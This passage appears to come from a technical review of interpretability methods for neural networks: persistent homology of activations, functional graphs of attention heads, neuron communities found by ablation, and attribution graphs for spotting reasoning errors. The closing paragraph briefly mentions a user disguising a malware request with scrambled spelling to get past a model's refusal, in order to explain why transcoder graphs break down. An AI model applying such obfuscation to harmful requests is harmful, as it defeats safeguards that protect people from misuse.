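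At each layer, the researchers connected every point to its 14 nearest neighbours and defined the distance between two points as the number of steps between them. They filled in groups of points that were at most two steps apart. These settings gave the right Betti numbers for the input, and the researchers used the same settings for every layer. In networks with ten layers, the nine disks gradually merged into fewer components, usually ending as one. This happened fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, a smooth function that squeezes totals between −1 and 1. Leaky ReLU, which divides negative totals by five instead of setting them to zero, fell in between.

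Naitzat and colleagues attribute the difference to reversibility. Tanh is reversible, so in exact arithmetic it can't merge separate pieces or close a hole, whereas ReLU turns many different values into zero. They suggest that tanh changes the topology only because computers round numbers. But leaky ReLU is also reversible, and rounding hardly affects it. Between layers of equal width, the weights normally define a reversible function too. The fall in the number of components with leaky ReLU must therefore mostly reflect a change in distances, with the disks moving close enough together for the nearest-neighbour graph to join them. This is still useful to know, because a classifier has to bring members of a class together, but it isn't strictly a change of topology.

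On MNIST, the picture depends on the scale. The researchers reduced each image to 50 numbers, trained networks to recognize a single digit and added up the Betti numbers for that digit's images:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, scale 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU, scale 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh, scale 1.5 | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 30 | 9 |
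| Tanh, scale 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 4 |

At the smaller scale, the totals fall almost steadily. At a scale of 2.5, there is little to simplify initially, and the tanh network's total rises to 14 halfway through.

Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021), in *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*, reached a conflicting conclusion from similar nine-disk data. They trained 100 ReLU networks and measured the loops in the area around the disks, rescaling each layer's point cloud to a diameter of 1 and using straight-line distances at every scale. Topological complexity did not fall steadily through the layers, and it tended to rise during training.

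Their definition of complexity explains some of the disagreement. They turn each loop into a triangular peak whose height is half the loop's lifetime, then take the norm of all the peaks. For loops that last from b to d, the norm is √(Σ (d − b)³ / 12). One loop with a lifetime of 0.4 therefore counts as much as eight with lifetimes of 0.2. A network could lose most of its loops and still become more complex by this measure if the remaining loops lasted longer.

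In Wheeler and colleagues' MNIST experiment with ten networks, the images of each digit seemed to lie along a line running outwards from the origin in the later layers. They used local homology, which treats everything beyond a certain distance from the origin as a single point. Two lines from the origin then meet again at that point and form a loop, and ten lines form nine independent loops. Higher complexity here can mean that the network has separated the digits more cleanly.

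The two sets of results are compatible, because the number of components and holes can fall at one fixed scale while the longest loops grow relative to the size of the point cloud. But Wheeler and colleagues refute the claim that topological complexity falls at every layer by every measure.

### Language models during fine-tuning

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, followed four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters through fine-tuning, further training that aimed to make them helpful, harmless or both. Each point represented a prompt by the model's activations at one layer for the prompt's last token. Each cloud contained 250 of these points, compared by straight-line distance. At each checkpoint, they computed persistence diagrams for 64 overlapping samples of 160 points, then measured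 how much the diagrams for loops changed from one checkpoint to the next.

Most of the movement came early. It peaked at step 15 or 20 in Gemma-3-1B and at step 5 or 10 in the two larger models, and then declined. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training goal, the early share of the movement was significantly larger than when the researchers shuffled the order of the checkpoints. They scaled each model's curve to its own peak, so the curves show when the loops changed but not which model changed most. In one example from Gemma, fine-tuning only slightly shortened the loops' lifetimes and reduced their number.

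Simpler measurements of the same clouds, such as the movement of their centre and the average distance between points, showed the same early burst of change. In Gemma, the centre's movement and the change in variance had subsided by about step 35, but the diagrams were still changing. Only this later change could contain information that the simpler measurements miss, and it might just be the sum of tiny shifts in many short loops.

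The paper also reports that different training goals had produced distinguishable topologies by the end of fine-tuning, but this result comes from one run per goal. The researchers repeated the early stage with three seeds for three of the models and found no detectable difference between the goals (p-values from 0.92 to 0.998).

The most revealing control was a cloud of random points with the same size and number of dimensions, which produced about 238 loops. Its persistence entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each component's share of the total lifetime, was 5.07. A sample of 160 points has 159 mergers, so the highest possible entropy is log 159, also 5.07. All the components in the random cloud must therefore merge at nearly the same distance. The language models' entropies after fine-tuning were also close to 5.07.

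In *TIPS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead treated the tokens of a single question as a cloud of points, after reducing the number of dimensions. They used seven summaries of the cloud's components and loops to recognize ambiguous or otherwise ill-posed questions. Across eight models, their method averaged 78.6 out of 100 on a two-way test, compared with 75.5 for the best rival method. The three component summaries depend only on the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, and the combined score doesn't show how much the four loop summaries contributed.

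### How many dimensions hide a loop

Persistent homology can miss even a plain circle if the points have many noisy coordinates. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, placed a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. The true loop no longer stood out in the persistence diagram.

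The noise adds an average of 2 × 50 × 0.25² = 6.25 to the squared distance between any two points. Two points at the same place on the circle end up about √6.25 = 2.5 apart instead of 0, and two points on opposite sides about √(4 + 6.25) = 3.2 apart instead of 2. The loop in a densely sampled circle normally lasts until the threshold reaches 1.73, the side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits inside. With the noise, the loop can only appear at about 2.5 and disappears at about 3.04, so its lifetime shrinks from 1.73 to about 0.54. Each distance also varies randomly by 0.25 or more, which creates false loops.

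Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*. If the number of points stays fixed while the number of noisy dimensions grows, the Vietoris–Rips diagram moves further and further from the true diagram, but the loops' lifetimes stay bounded. This is consistent with the stability theorem, which allows the diagram to move more when the points move more. The noise in each coordinate is small, but in 50 dimensions it moves a typical point by 0.25 × √50 = 1.77.

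Activations have no measurement error, but prompt differences unrelated to the structure of interest can have the same effect. The language models in the fine-tuning experiment have over a thousand dimensions per layer, and each sample had only 160 points.

Short loops may also reflect curvature instead of holes. Suppose three points on a flat surface are each 1 unit apart, and a disk grows around each. The disks touch at a radius of 0.5, leaving a small gap that closes at 0.577. On a sphere of radius 1, with distances measured along the surface, the gap closes at 0.587, so it lasts about 12% longer, although neither surface has a hole there. A Vietoris–Rips complex would fill this triangle immediately, but larger rings of points leave similar gaps. If the average loop lifetime changes during training, the point cloud may have bent or become denser without gaining or losing a hole.

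Reducing the number of dimensions first only partly solves the problem. Hiraoka and colleagues studied normalized principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which the points vary most and rescales them. They proved that this keeps the error in the diagram bounded as dimensions are added, but also that noise still dominates the reduced cloud. Damrich and colleagues point out that the method also requires knowing the true number of dimensions in advance.

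Damrich and colleagues had more success when they connected each point to its nearest neighbours and used effective resistance, a distance based on how many steps a random walker takes on average to get from one point to another and back. This distance recovered the circle in 50 dimensions. Counting the steps on the shortest route, as Naitzat and colleagues did, worked less well, probably because a single stray edge across the circle creates a shortcut that a random walker would seldom take. This weakness matters less for the nine disks, which had no noise, than for the MNIST images.

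## Measuring organisation from similar activity

In the last section, each point in a cloud of activations represented an input, and two points lay close together if the network responded to them alike. The same activations also show which neurons or attention heads respond alike across many inputs. Connecting those that do gives a functional graph. Neuroscientists rely on such graphs because they know the physical wiring of a living brain only roughly. A language model's wiring is fully known, but researchers have borrowed the method to study how its parts behave together.

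### From recordings to a graph

Hlinka, Hartman and colleagues, in *Small-world property of functional connectivity revisited*, applied the procedure to 84 healthy volunteers:

1. Record activity. A scanner took 240 images of each resting volunteer's brain over ten minutes. The researchers divided the brain into 90 regions, so each region had a series of 240 numbers.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair. The 90 regions make 4,005 pairs, and each pair gets a correlation, which is 1 if the two series rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they have no linear relationship.
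3. Keep the strongest pairs as edges. The researchers kept the top 20%, or 801 edges.
4. Compute the graph measures and compare them with those of random graphs.

Huang and colleagues replaced the brain regions with attention heads and the scans with 400 questions from DRE-Bench, a test of abstract reasoning. Half the questions had rules about the attributes of objects (Level 1) and half had spatial rules (Level 2). The researchers kept the strongest 25% of pairs of heads as edges. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads, so its graph has 56,364 edges.

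A brain region has one number per scan, but a head has a list of numbers per question, so an ordinary correlation can't compare two heads directly. Huang and colleagues first reduced each head's activity to the directions that account for 99% of its variation. They then used canonical correlation, which finds the weighted mixture of one head's numbers and the weighted mixture of the other's that correlate most strongly across the questions, then the next-best pair, and so on. Finally, they transformed each correlation ρ into ½ log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which stretches the high values, and added up the results. For example, correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 give 1.47 + 0.55 = 2.02.

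Because the score is a sum, it also depends on how many directions the heads have. Twenty correlations of 0.5 give a score of 11.0, while five correlations of 0.9 give 7.4. Two heads with complicated, loosely related activity can therefore be connected in the graph when two heads with simple, closely matching activity are not. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of directions affects the score, but they don't test how much it affects the graph.

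### Efficiency, hubs and bridges

In the earlier graph of two triangles joined by a bridge, seven pairs of nodes are one step apart, four are two steps apart and four are three steps apart. Its global efficiency, the average of 1 divided by path length, is (7 + 4/2 + 4/3)/15 = 0.69. Without the bridge, the average path length would be infinite because no route would connect the triangles, but the efficiency would fall to 6/15 = 0.4 because unconnected pairs count as 0. Efficiency is therefore convenient for graphs that may be disconnected.

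Brain researchers usually define the small-world index as (C/C_rand) / (L/L_rand), where C is the average clustering coefficient, L is the average path length and "rand" marks the values in random graphs. Huang and colleagues multiply C/C_rand by relative efficiency instead of dividing it by relative path length. In their graphs, relative efficiency can hardly raise the index. When a quarter of all pairs have an edge, and no small group of heads has most of the edges, nearly every other pair in a shuffled graph is two steps apart. The shuffled graph's efficiency is then about 0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625, which is the maximum for any graph with that many edges, so an index well above 1 must come almost entirely from clustering.

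Other measures describe a single node's place among the modules. The participation coefficient is

P = 1 − Σ (sₖ/s)²,

where s is the node's total connection weight and sₖ is the part that goes to module k. A head with nine tenths of its weight in its own module and one tenth in another has P = 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. A head that divides its weight 4 : 3 : 3 among three modules has P = 0.66 and acts as a bridge between them. A low P doesn't make a node a hub, since it may have only a few weak connections. For that, researchers use a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a node's number of connections lies above the average for its module. A node with a high z-score and a low P is a hub within its module.

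Huang and colleagues call P the bridge score and don't use the z-score. They add a core score, which is the share of a head's weight that stays in its own module. The two heads above have core scores of 0.9 and 0.4.

### Attention heads and reasoning

Huang and colleagues compared the index with how well each model predicted the correct answers. They measured this by the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token of the answer, so lower is better. A loss of 0.082 corresponds to a typical probability of 92%.

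| Model | Attention heads | Loss, Level 1 | Index, Level 1 | Loss, Level 2 | Index, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1,600 | 0.082 | 1.82 | 0.241 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 0.095 | 1.59 | 0.281 | 1.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 0.098 | 1.38 | 0.299 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 0.114 | 1.22 | 0.340 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 0.138 | 1.19 | 0.341 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.169 | 0.92 | 0.580 | 0.93 |

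The index and the loss put the six models in the same order on both levels, but so does the number of parameters. Six models from two families can't show whether the index adds any information beyond model size. The number of heads also triples from the smallest model to the largest, which could change the index by itself. Huang and colleagues tried several densities and chose 25% because it gave a consistent comparison across model families. That is a reasonable choice, but it doesn't show how well the pattern holds at other densities.

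The seven training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B avoid the problem of size because they all have the same heads. Between steps 4,000 and 143,000, the Level 1 loss fell from 0.51 to 0.14 and the Level 1 index rose from 0.68 to 1.01. On Level 2, the loss fell from 0.83 to 0.37 and the index rose from 0.46 to 1.19. However, the loss and the index changed at different times. Most of the fall in Level 1 loss came between steps 30,000 and 71,000, when it dropped from 0.43 to 0.17 while the index rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. Over the next 42,000 steps, the index rose to 0.98 and the loss barely changed. If small-world organisation supported reasoning directly, the largest changes in the two should coincide.

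Six of the seven snapshots have an index below 1 on both levels, and so does Llama-3.2-1B. By the usual standard, these graphs aren't small-world, since their clustering, their efficiency or both are lower than in the shuffled graphs. The paper gives only the product, so it isn't clear which is lower. It also lists standard deviations over three seeds that can exceed the index, such as 0.68 ± 0.85. Taken literally, they would obscure the trend. The tidy ordering of the averages suggests that the deviations may be in different units from the index, but the paper doesn't say so.

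Huang and colleagues then looked at individual attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B. They estimated a head's importance from how fast the loss would change if its output were scaled slightly up or down. Of the most important quarter of heads, 89.3% (150 of 168) had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 36.9% (186 of 504) of the rest. The paper reports this difference for only one model.

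The result for core scores is harder to interpret. The paper reports scores above the median for 49.4% of the important heads and 23.8% of the others. That is about 30% of all heads, when about half should be above the median. Either many heads tie at the median or the cut-off was something else.

### The pruning test

In the pruning experiment, Huang and colleagues ranked the heads on each score, converted the ranks to values between 0 and 1, and gave each head a pruning priority of bridge rank × (1 − core rank). They used a layer's average priority to decide how much to remove from the whole layer, including its neurons, then used the priorities of individual heads to divide the attention cuts among them. They chose which individual weights to remove using two existing methods, SparseGPT and Wanda.

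Pruning half the weights of Llama-3-8B with Wanda gave a perplexity of 11.86 with equal pruning everywhere, 11.12 with the best rival method of allocating the pruning, and 10.14 with the graph scores. The graph scores also gave the best average accuracy on seven question-answering tests for all six models. On a set of grid puzzles, however, their advantage was smaller than the variation between runs. In the copying puzzles, Qwen3-8B produced a grid of the wrong shape 12% of the time before pruning, 56% after pruning with the graph scores, and 61% after pruning without them.

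Most of the benefit came from deciding how much to prune each layer. In Qwen3-8B, with 70% of the weights removed by Wanda, perplexity was 52.6 with the full method, 5.7 higher with only the layer scores and 45.0 higher with only the head scores. Heads in the same layer take their input from the same residual stream, so their activity may well be similar, and the communities may partly reflect depth. The graph scores beat a method that prunes later layers more. But there was no test with the scores shuffled among the heads of each layer, which would show whether a head's place in the graph matters.

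The graph also didn't need to come from reasoning questions, since graphs built from school mathematics, science questions or general knowledge worked about equally well. This makes the method more practical but weakens its connection to reasoning in particular. The pruning test is evidence that the graph helps identify which parts of a model can lose weights with the least harm, but it doesn't show that a small-world arrangement makes a model reason better.

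### Two other ways to find groups

Components can also be similar in what they are useful for. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) used this kind of similarity to build a graph for Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, a related model. The nodes are the models' weight matrices, seven in each layer. They took 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT list which of 53 skills, such as planning or working memory, each question required. They also pruned the model separately for each set and scored each matrix by how much of it remained, lowering the score when pruning changed the accuracy a lot. They then combined these scores with the skill lists to give each matrix a skill profile.

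The weight of an edge between two matrices is calculated by multiplying their values for each skill and adding up the products. All the values are positive, so the weight reflects the matrices' general importance as well as their similarity. With only two skills, matrices with the opposite profiles (10, 1) and (1, 10) would have an edge of weight 20, while two matrices with the identical profile (3, 1) would have one of weight 10. Bhandari and colleagues found communities of matrices with distinct mixtures of skills. But when they grouped the skills by the matrices each skill relied on, the groups didn't match the categories psychologists use, such as memory and language. The agreement score was between −0.05 and 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

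Bhandari and colleagues tested each community by fine-tuning the model on question sets that matched the community's skill profile. They trained either the community's matrices, an equal number of others, all the matrices or none. Training everything gave the highest accuracy. Training the community changed its weights the most but gave no clear advantage over training the other matrices. The comparison was demanding, because each replacement was a matrix of the same type from one or two layers away, which might do similar work. Even so, if a community stored a set of skills, training nearby matrices shouldn't have worked as well. They conclude that skills are spread widely through the model, and they compare this to the brains of birds.

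Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped neurons and texts at the same time, without building a graph. They recorded how strongly the neurons in three Qwen2.5 models responded to 7,000 texts and standardized each neuron's values. An algorithm then divided the neurons and texts into paired groups, so that each group of neurons was especially active on its own group of texts. It moved one neuron or text at a time to the group that most improved a score based on this activity, with a penalty for very small groups. The modules are called "decoupled" because each neuron belongs to exactly one.

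In the 7-billion-parameter model with ten groups, neurons were on average 0.70 standard deviations more active than usual on their own group's texts. Independent random numbers would give about 0.06. Many neurons therefore respond together, but k-means, a much older method, reached 0.64. Yu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognize seven kinds of text, such as coding and translation, from the average activity of each of the ten groups. The classifier was right for 75% of new texts, compared with 71% for k-means and 14% for guessing. They didn't try random groups of neurons, which might also have done fairly well.

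Another language model read the texts that activated each group most, then named the group. In an example with five groups, the texts were instructions to play a role, short requests, text in languages other than English, creative writing and programming problems. Some of these are types of prompt more than abilities. Yu and colleagues didn't switch off or retrain any group, so it remains unknown whether, for example, the programming neurons are necessary for programming.

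### When two similarities imply a third

A graph of similar activity tends to have many triangles even if the system behind it has no special organisation. Suppose that the activity of B has a correlation of 0.8 with that of A and 0.8 with that of C. The correlation r between A and C then has a lower limit:

r_AC ≥ r_AB × r_BC − √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²)) = 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

If the activity of unit B has a correlation of 0.8 with that of both A and C, and A and C are related only through B, then A and C have a correlation of 0.64. With a cut-off of 0.6, all three pairs are joined by edges and form a triangle, although only two relationships produced it. In a random graph with a quarter of the possible edges, A and C would be joined one time in four.

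Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012), in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, demonstrated the effect with a simulation. They connected 100 nodes at random, with each pair having a 10% chance of a connection. At each of 300 time steps, a node's activity was a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' previous activity plus random noise. The researchers then built a functional graph from the correlations, with the same number of edges as the real wiring:

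| | Random wiring | Functional graph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering coefficient | 0.108 | 0.236 | 2.18 |
| Average path length | 2.157 | 2.308 | 1.07 |

A system wired entirely at random has a small-world index of 2.18/1.07 = 2.04. Longer recordings wouldn't remove the bias, because it remained when the researchers calculated the exact correlations that an endless recording would give. The bias was usually strongest in sparse graphs. Comparing each graph with random graphs in which every node kept its degree, as Huang and colleagues do, weakened the bias but didn't eliminate it.

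Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore (2012) showed in *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity* that correlation graphs are inherently more clustered than random ones. Partial correlation, which measures how two nodes are related after accounting for the others, gives graphs that are less clustered than random ones. Zalesky et al. still recommend using correlation, but comparing the graphs with random ones that reproduce its built-in clustering.

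The bias could account for most of the small-world structure in the scans of the 84 volunteers. Their functional graphs had an average index of 2.33. Hlinka and colleagues fitted a simple model of how activity in each region influences the others, and it gave an index of 2.32. When they scrambled the influences at random, the index was still 2.18, a small but statistically significant difference from the real data. *Small-world bias of correlation networks*, a 2017 paper by the same group, reports a similar result for air temperatures around the world, where scrambled models had an index at least as high as that of the real data.

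Short recordings add a separate bias. According to *Unraveling Spurious Properties of Interaction Networks* (2012), even independent processes can give graphs that look small-world when the recordings have limited length. Canonical correlation is especially prone to chance matches because it searches for the mixtures of directions that match best. If two unrelated heads each had 100 directions of random variation, their strongest canonical correlation over 400 questions would be about 0.87. Over the 200 questions of a single level, it would be exactly 1, because the two heads together would have enough directions to fit a perfect match. Huang and colleagues don't report how many directions their heads kept.

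It is uncertain how strongly the three-way bias affects attention heads. With lists of numbers, B can share some directions with A and different ones with C, so A and C need not be similar at all. The early Pythia snapshots also have a low index, so the procedure doesn't automatically produce a high one. But *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information* extends the argument for the bias from ordinary correlation to mutual information, a more general measure of dependence. A model whose heads are more strongly correlated overall might also get a higher index without being better organised.

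Huang and colleagues cite Hosseini and Kesler (2013) for their method of shuffling edges, but Hosseini and Kesler warn against relying on it for correlation graphs. Their brain-imaging study, *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters*, correlated the volumes of 90 brain regions in 28 young survivors of leukaemia and 31 healthy people. They compared the resulting graphs with three kinds of random graph and found that shuffling edges overstates how small-world a correlation graph is. The choice of random graph also affected the comparison between the two groups of people, and in denser graphs it could change which group had the higher value. The ranking of two language models might therefore depend on this choice too.

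## Measuring organisation from causal influence

Two components can have similar activity even if the output depends on only one of them. Suppose neurons R and S always have the same activation, but every weight leading out of S is zero. A functional graph connects them with the strongest possible edge, although switching off S would not change the output. A graph that connects components that influence the same outputs would leave S out.

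The direct way to measure influence is ablation, which means switching a component off and seeing how the prediction changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, that would take 458,752 runs per prompt, one for each neuron. Gradient-based attribution estimates all these effects from one run and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to find how fast the output changes with each internal number. If h is a neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's first-choice next token, the neuron's score is

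|h × ∂log p/∂h|.

Suppose h is 2 and log p rises by 0.3 for each unit of h. The score is 0.6, so switching the neuron off should lower log p by about 0.6, which cuts p to 55% of its value. The estimate is exact only if log p changes at a constant rate between h = 2 and h = 0. The score is too low for a neuron whose effect has levelled off, because a small change in its activation then makes almost no difference.

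Shilov and colleagues compared several ways of choosing important neurons. With each, they ran their whole community-finding procedure on a million prompts and counted the prompts on which some community passed their ablation tests. Some community passed on 9.94% of prompts with the score above, 6.31% with the gradient alone, and 2.72% with the activation alone. The comparison favours gradients somewhat, since ablation tests measure influence. Functional graphs also use activity less crudely, by correlating it across neurons rather than picking the most active ones. Still, the large gap suggests that high activity is a poor guide to which neurons matter together.

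### From ten million prompts to communities

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on ten million prompts, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text. At the last token of each prompt, score every neuron and list the top five in each layer.
2. Join the pairs of neurons that appear in these lists together far more often than chance would produce, using each pair's z-score as the edge weight.
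3. Divide the graph into communities with the Leiden algorithm, an improved version of Louvain, at six levels of detail.
4. Remove 17 "always on" neurons, which are in the top five on more than a fifth of prompts, and drop any community with more than 128 neurons.
5. Test the remaining communities on about ten million new prompts.

The resolution, γ, controls how finely the algorithm divides the network into communities. Each pair of neurons in a community adds its z-score minus γ to the total that the algorithm tries to maximize. Suppose three neurons form pairs with z-scores of 400, 400 and 100. At γ = 128, the trio's total is 900 − 384 = 516 and the best pair's is 272, so the trio stays together. At γ = 256, the trio's total is 132 and the best pair's is 144, so the algorithm splits off one neuron. Because γ is a constant, maximizing this total doesn't merge small groups just because the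 graph is large, as maximizing modularity Q can.

The tests measure how far an ablation changes the prediction, using the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is a token's original probability and q its new one. If the model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token keeps a probability of 82%, and 0.7 means that it falls to 50%. A community explains part of a prediction if it passes three tests in the same set of layers:

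- Necessity: switching off the community changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: switching off all the other neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, changes it by at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity: switching off the community as well changes it by at least 0.7. Without this test, almost any community would seem sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't need.

The attention heads and the neurons in all other layers stay on throughout, so even a community that passes explains only part of the computation.

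### Six neurons for "an"

One community makes the model predict a word that begins with a vowel after "an". It consists of six of the 86,016 neurons in six layers. Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. The median was 0.053 when only the community and four always-on neurons were left active in those layers. Removing the community changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

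Removing everything except the always-on neurons gave a median of 3.15, a lower median than removing only the six. Some of the other neurons in those layers probably promote words that don't fit, and the community normally outweighs them.

The six neurons can largely replace one another. On 100 prompts where the community passed the tests, the researchers tried keeping each possible subset of the six. With none of them, the mean divergence was 4.56. With only the neuron in layer 14, it was 0.68, and adding the one in layer 5 brought it down to 0.07. But when any single neuron was removed from the six, the divergence was still only 0.06 to 0.07, so someone who tested the neurons by removing them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Other communities depend on a single member. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from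 0.05 to 7.37.

### One prompt in ten

At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. A single community did so across at least four layers on 8.7% of the prompts, and across at least twelve on 3.3%. To compare these results with random groups, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community's size and layers. In the million-prompt experiment, the shuffled communities covered 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. Some of the coverage therefore comes from individually powerful neurons, but most of it depends on which neurons the method groups together.

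The communities mostly handle small, local word choices. A language model classified the communities found at one resolution by function, labelling 42.3% as completing common phrases and 19.5% as suppressing a particular token. It labelled only 3.7% as involving retrieval or computation, such as addition. Some labels may be wrong, because nobody checked all of them.

The remaining 90% of prompts may involve computations spread over too many neurons to form a small community. But the method could also miss small groups for several reasons:

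- The ten million prompts may include too few examples of a behaviour.
- At each resolution, a neuron can belong to only one community, which may separate it from others it works with.
- The scores cover only the last token. In "2+5=", neurons that read the 2 and the 5 at earlier positions would not appear.
- A prediction that survives the loss of the tested layers can't pass the layer test, however well organized those layers are.

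Adding resolutions would hardly help, since 14 of them covered 10.37%. The 10.3% is therefore the share of predictions this procedure can partly explain, and the share that depends on small groups of neurons could be higher.

### Graphs of single reasoning steps

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, unlike communities, which summarize millions. The graph's nodes are features from transcoders, which are networks that imitate a model's layers of neurons.

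In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) asked whether measurements of this graph reveal mistakes. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step and built a graph at the last token of each step. They pruned each graph to the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then computed statistics such as its density and the number of active features in each layer. They trained a classifier on these statistics to tell wrong steps from right ones.

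The table gives the AUROC, which is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50. The best competing method in each row is a measure of the model's confidence computed from its output.

| Tested on | Best rival | Trained on Boolean logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on word problems | Trained on all three |
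|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 58.81 | 75.87 | 61.58 | 45.77 | 65.18 |
| Arithmetic | 76.45 | 69.59 | 92.47 | 55.11 | 90.51 |
| Word problems | 62.55 | 44.37 | 57.04 | 70.17 | 70.62 |

When the training and test problems are of the same kind, the graph statistics clearly outperform the rival methods. They are still far from a usable error detector, partly because errors are rare: only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong. To catch 95% of those errors, the classifier would also flag 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of 120 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms.

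The classifiers lose most of their advantage when they are tested on a kind of problem they weren't trained on. A classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on word problems than the confidence measure, although both tasks involve sums. Two of the scores are below 50, so those classifiers tended to rank correct steps as more suspicious than incorrect ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks have different signatures. A single classifier trained on all three tasks did well on arithmetic and word problems, but its training data included examples of both.

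*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in lines of code written by the small model Gemma-2-2B. The AUROC was 79.89 for Python, 72.21 for C++ and 68.06 for Java, while no competing method exceeded 60. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on another scored only 53 to 62. These scores are too close to chance (50) to support the paper's claims of robust generalization and universal signatures of error. The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4o judged each line and nobody ran the code to check.

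*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) looked for types of failure without training a classifier. It analysed the graphs of 23 failures on instruction-following, coding and mathematics tests. No single structural measurement divided the failures into clearly separate groups. This makes a simple structural signature of failure less likely, though a combination of measurements could still be useful.

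### How much of the signal is structure

The statistics in Zhao and colleagues' classifier include many that don't describe the graph's shape. The researchers sorted them into three families and left out one at a time on the arithmetic task:

| Family left out | What it contains | AUROC | Correct steps flagged when 95% of errors are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.47 | 37% |
| Global statistics | Number of nodes, probability of the likeliest next token, spread of the output probabilities | 89.62 | 45% |
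| Node statistics | Size of activations, influence scores, active features in each layer | 88.31 | 49% |
| Topology | Density, central nodes, separate components, path lengths, edge weights | 90.89 | 39% |

Leaving out topology reduced performance the least. Without information about density, paths or components, the classifier still beat the best rival by 14 points. Most of its success therefore doesn't depend on the graph's shape, although the other families do use the transcoder features and their influence. The families also overlap, so this experiment can't show how well the classifier would do with topology alone.

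It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from training the classifier. The confidence measures needed no training, while the graph classifier learned from about 124,000 labelled arithmetic steps. The other trained methods were probes, which classify a step from the model's average activations during it, and they scored only about 54 on arithmetic. A classifier trained on only the output probabilities would have been a useful comparison, since the graph statistics already include those probabilities.

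### What the graph inherits from its construction

Pruning affects most of the other measurements. To decide what to prune, Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their total influence on the output through all paths. They divide the absolute value of each edge entering a node by the total for that node, multiply these shares along each path, and add up the paths. Suppose an output receives edges of +3 and −2 from two features, which gives them shares of 0.6 and 0.4. If a token supplies half of the first feature's input and all of the second's, its influence is 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.7. If the features' inputs are all positive, though, the token's net effect is about 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it slightly lowers the output despite its high influence score.

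For one acronym prompt, a pruning threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes, while a threshold of 0.7 left 27. Density is the number of edges divided by n(n − 1), where n is the number of nodes, so this difference in size alone could change it about ninefold. If every node had ten incoming edges, the density would be 0.043 with 236 nodes and 0.38 with 27. Using the same threshold for every graph makes comparisons fairer but doesn't make the measurements independent, because a graph in which a few features have most of the influence will keep fewer nodes, which tends to raise its density.

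The choice of transcoder also affects path length. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the output of every later layer, while Zhao and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 in the graph built with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 in a graph built with separate ones. For a prompt about which country goes with Copenhagen, the separate transcoders produced a path of seven features that all represented the city. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer. A long path may therefore reflect repetition rather than many steps of reasoning.

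The correction terms for whatever the transcoders miss appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there. In one comparison, using the cross-layer transcoder allowed 61% of the influence on the output to be traced back to the prompt, while using separate transcoders allowed only 37%. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. If both the model and the transcoders do worse on unusual text, wrong answers will tend to have more fragmented graphs, even if the model's own computation isn't fragmented.

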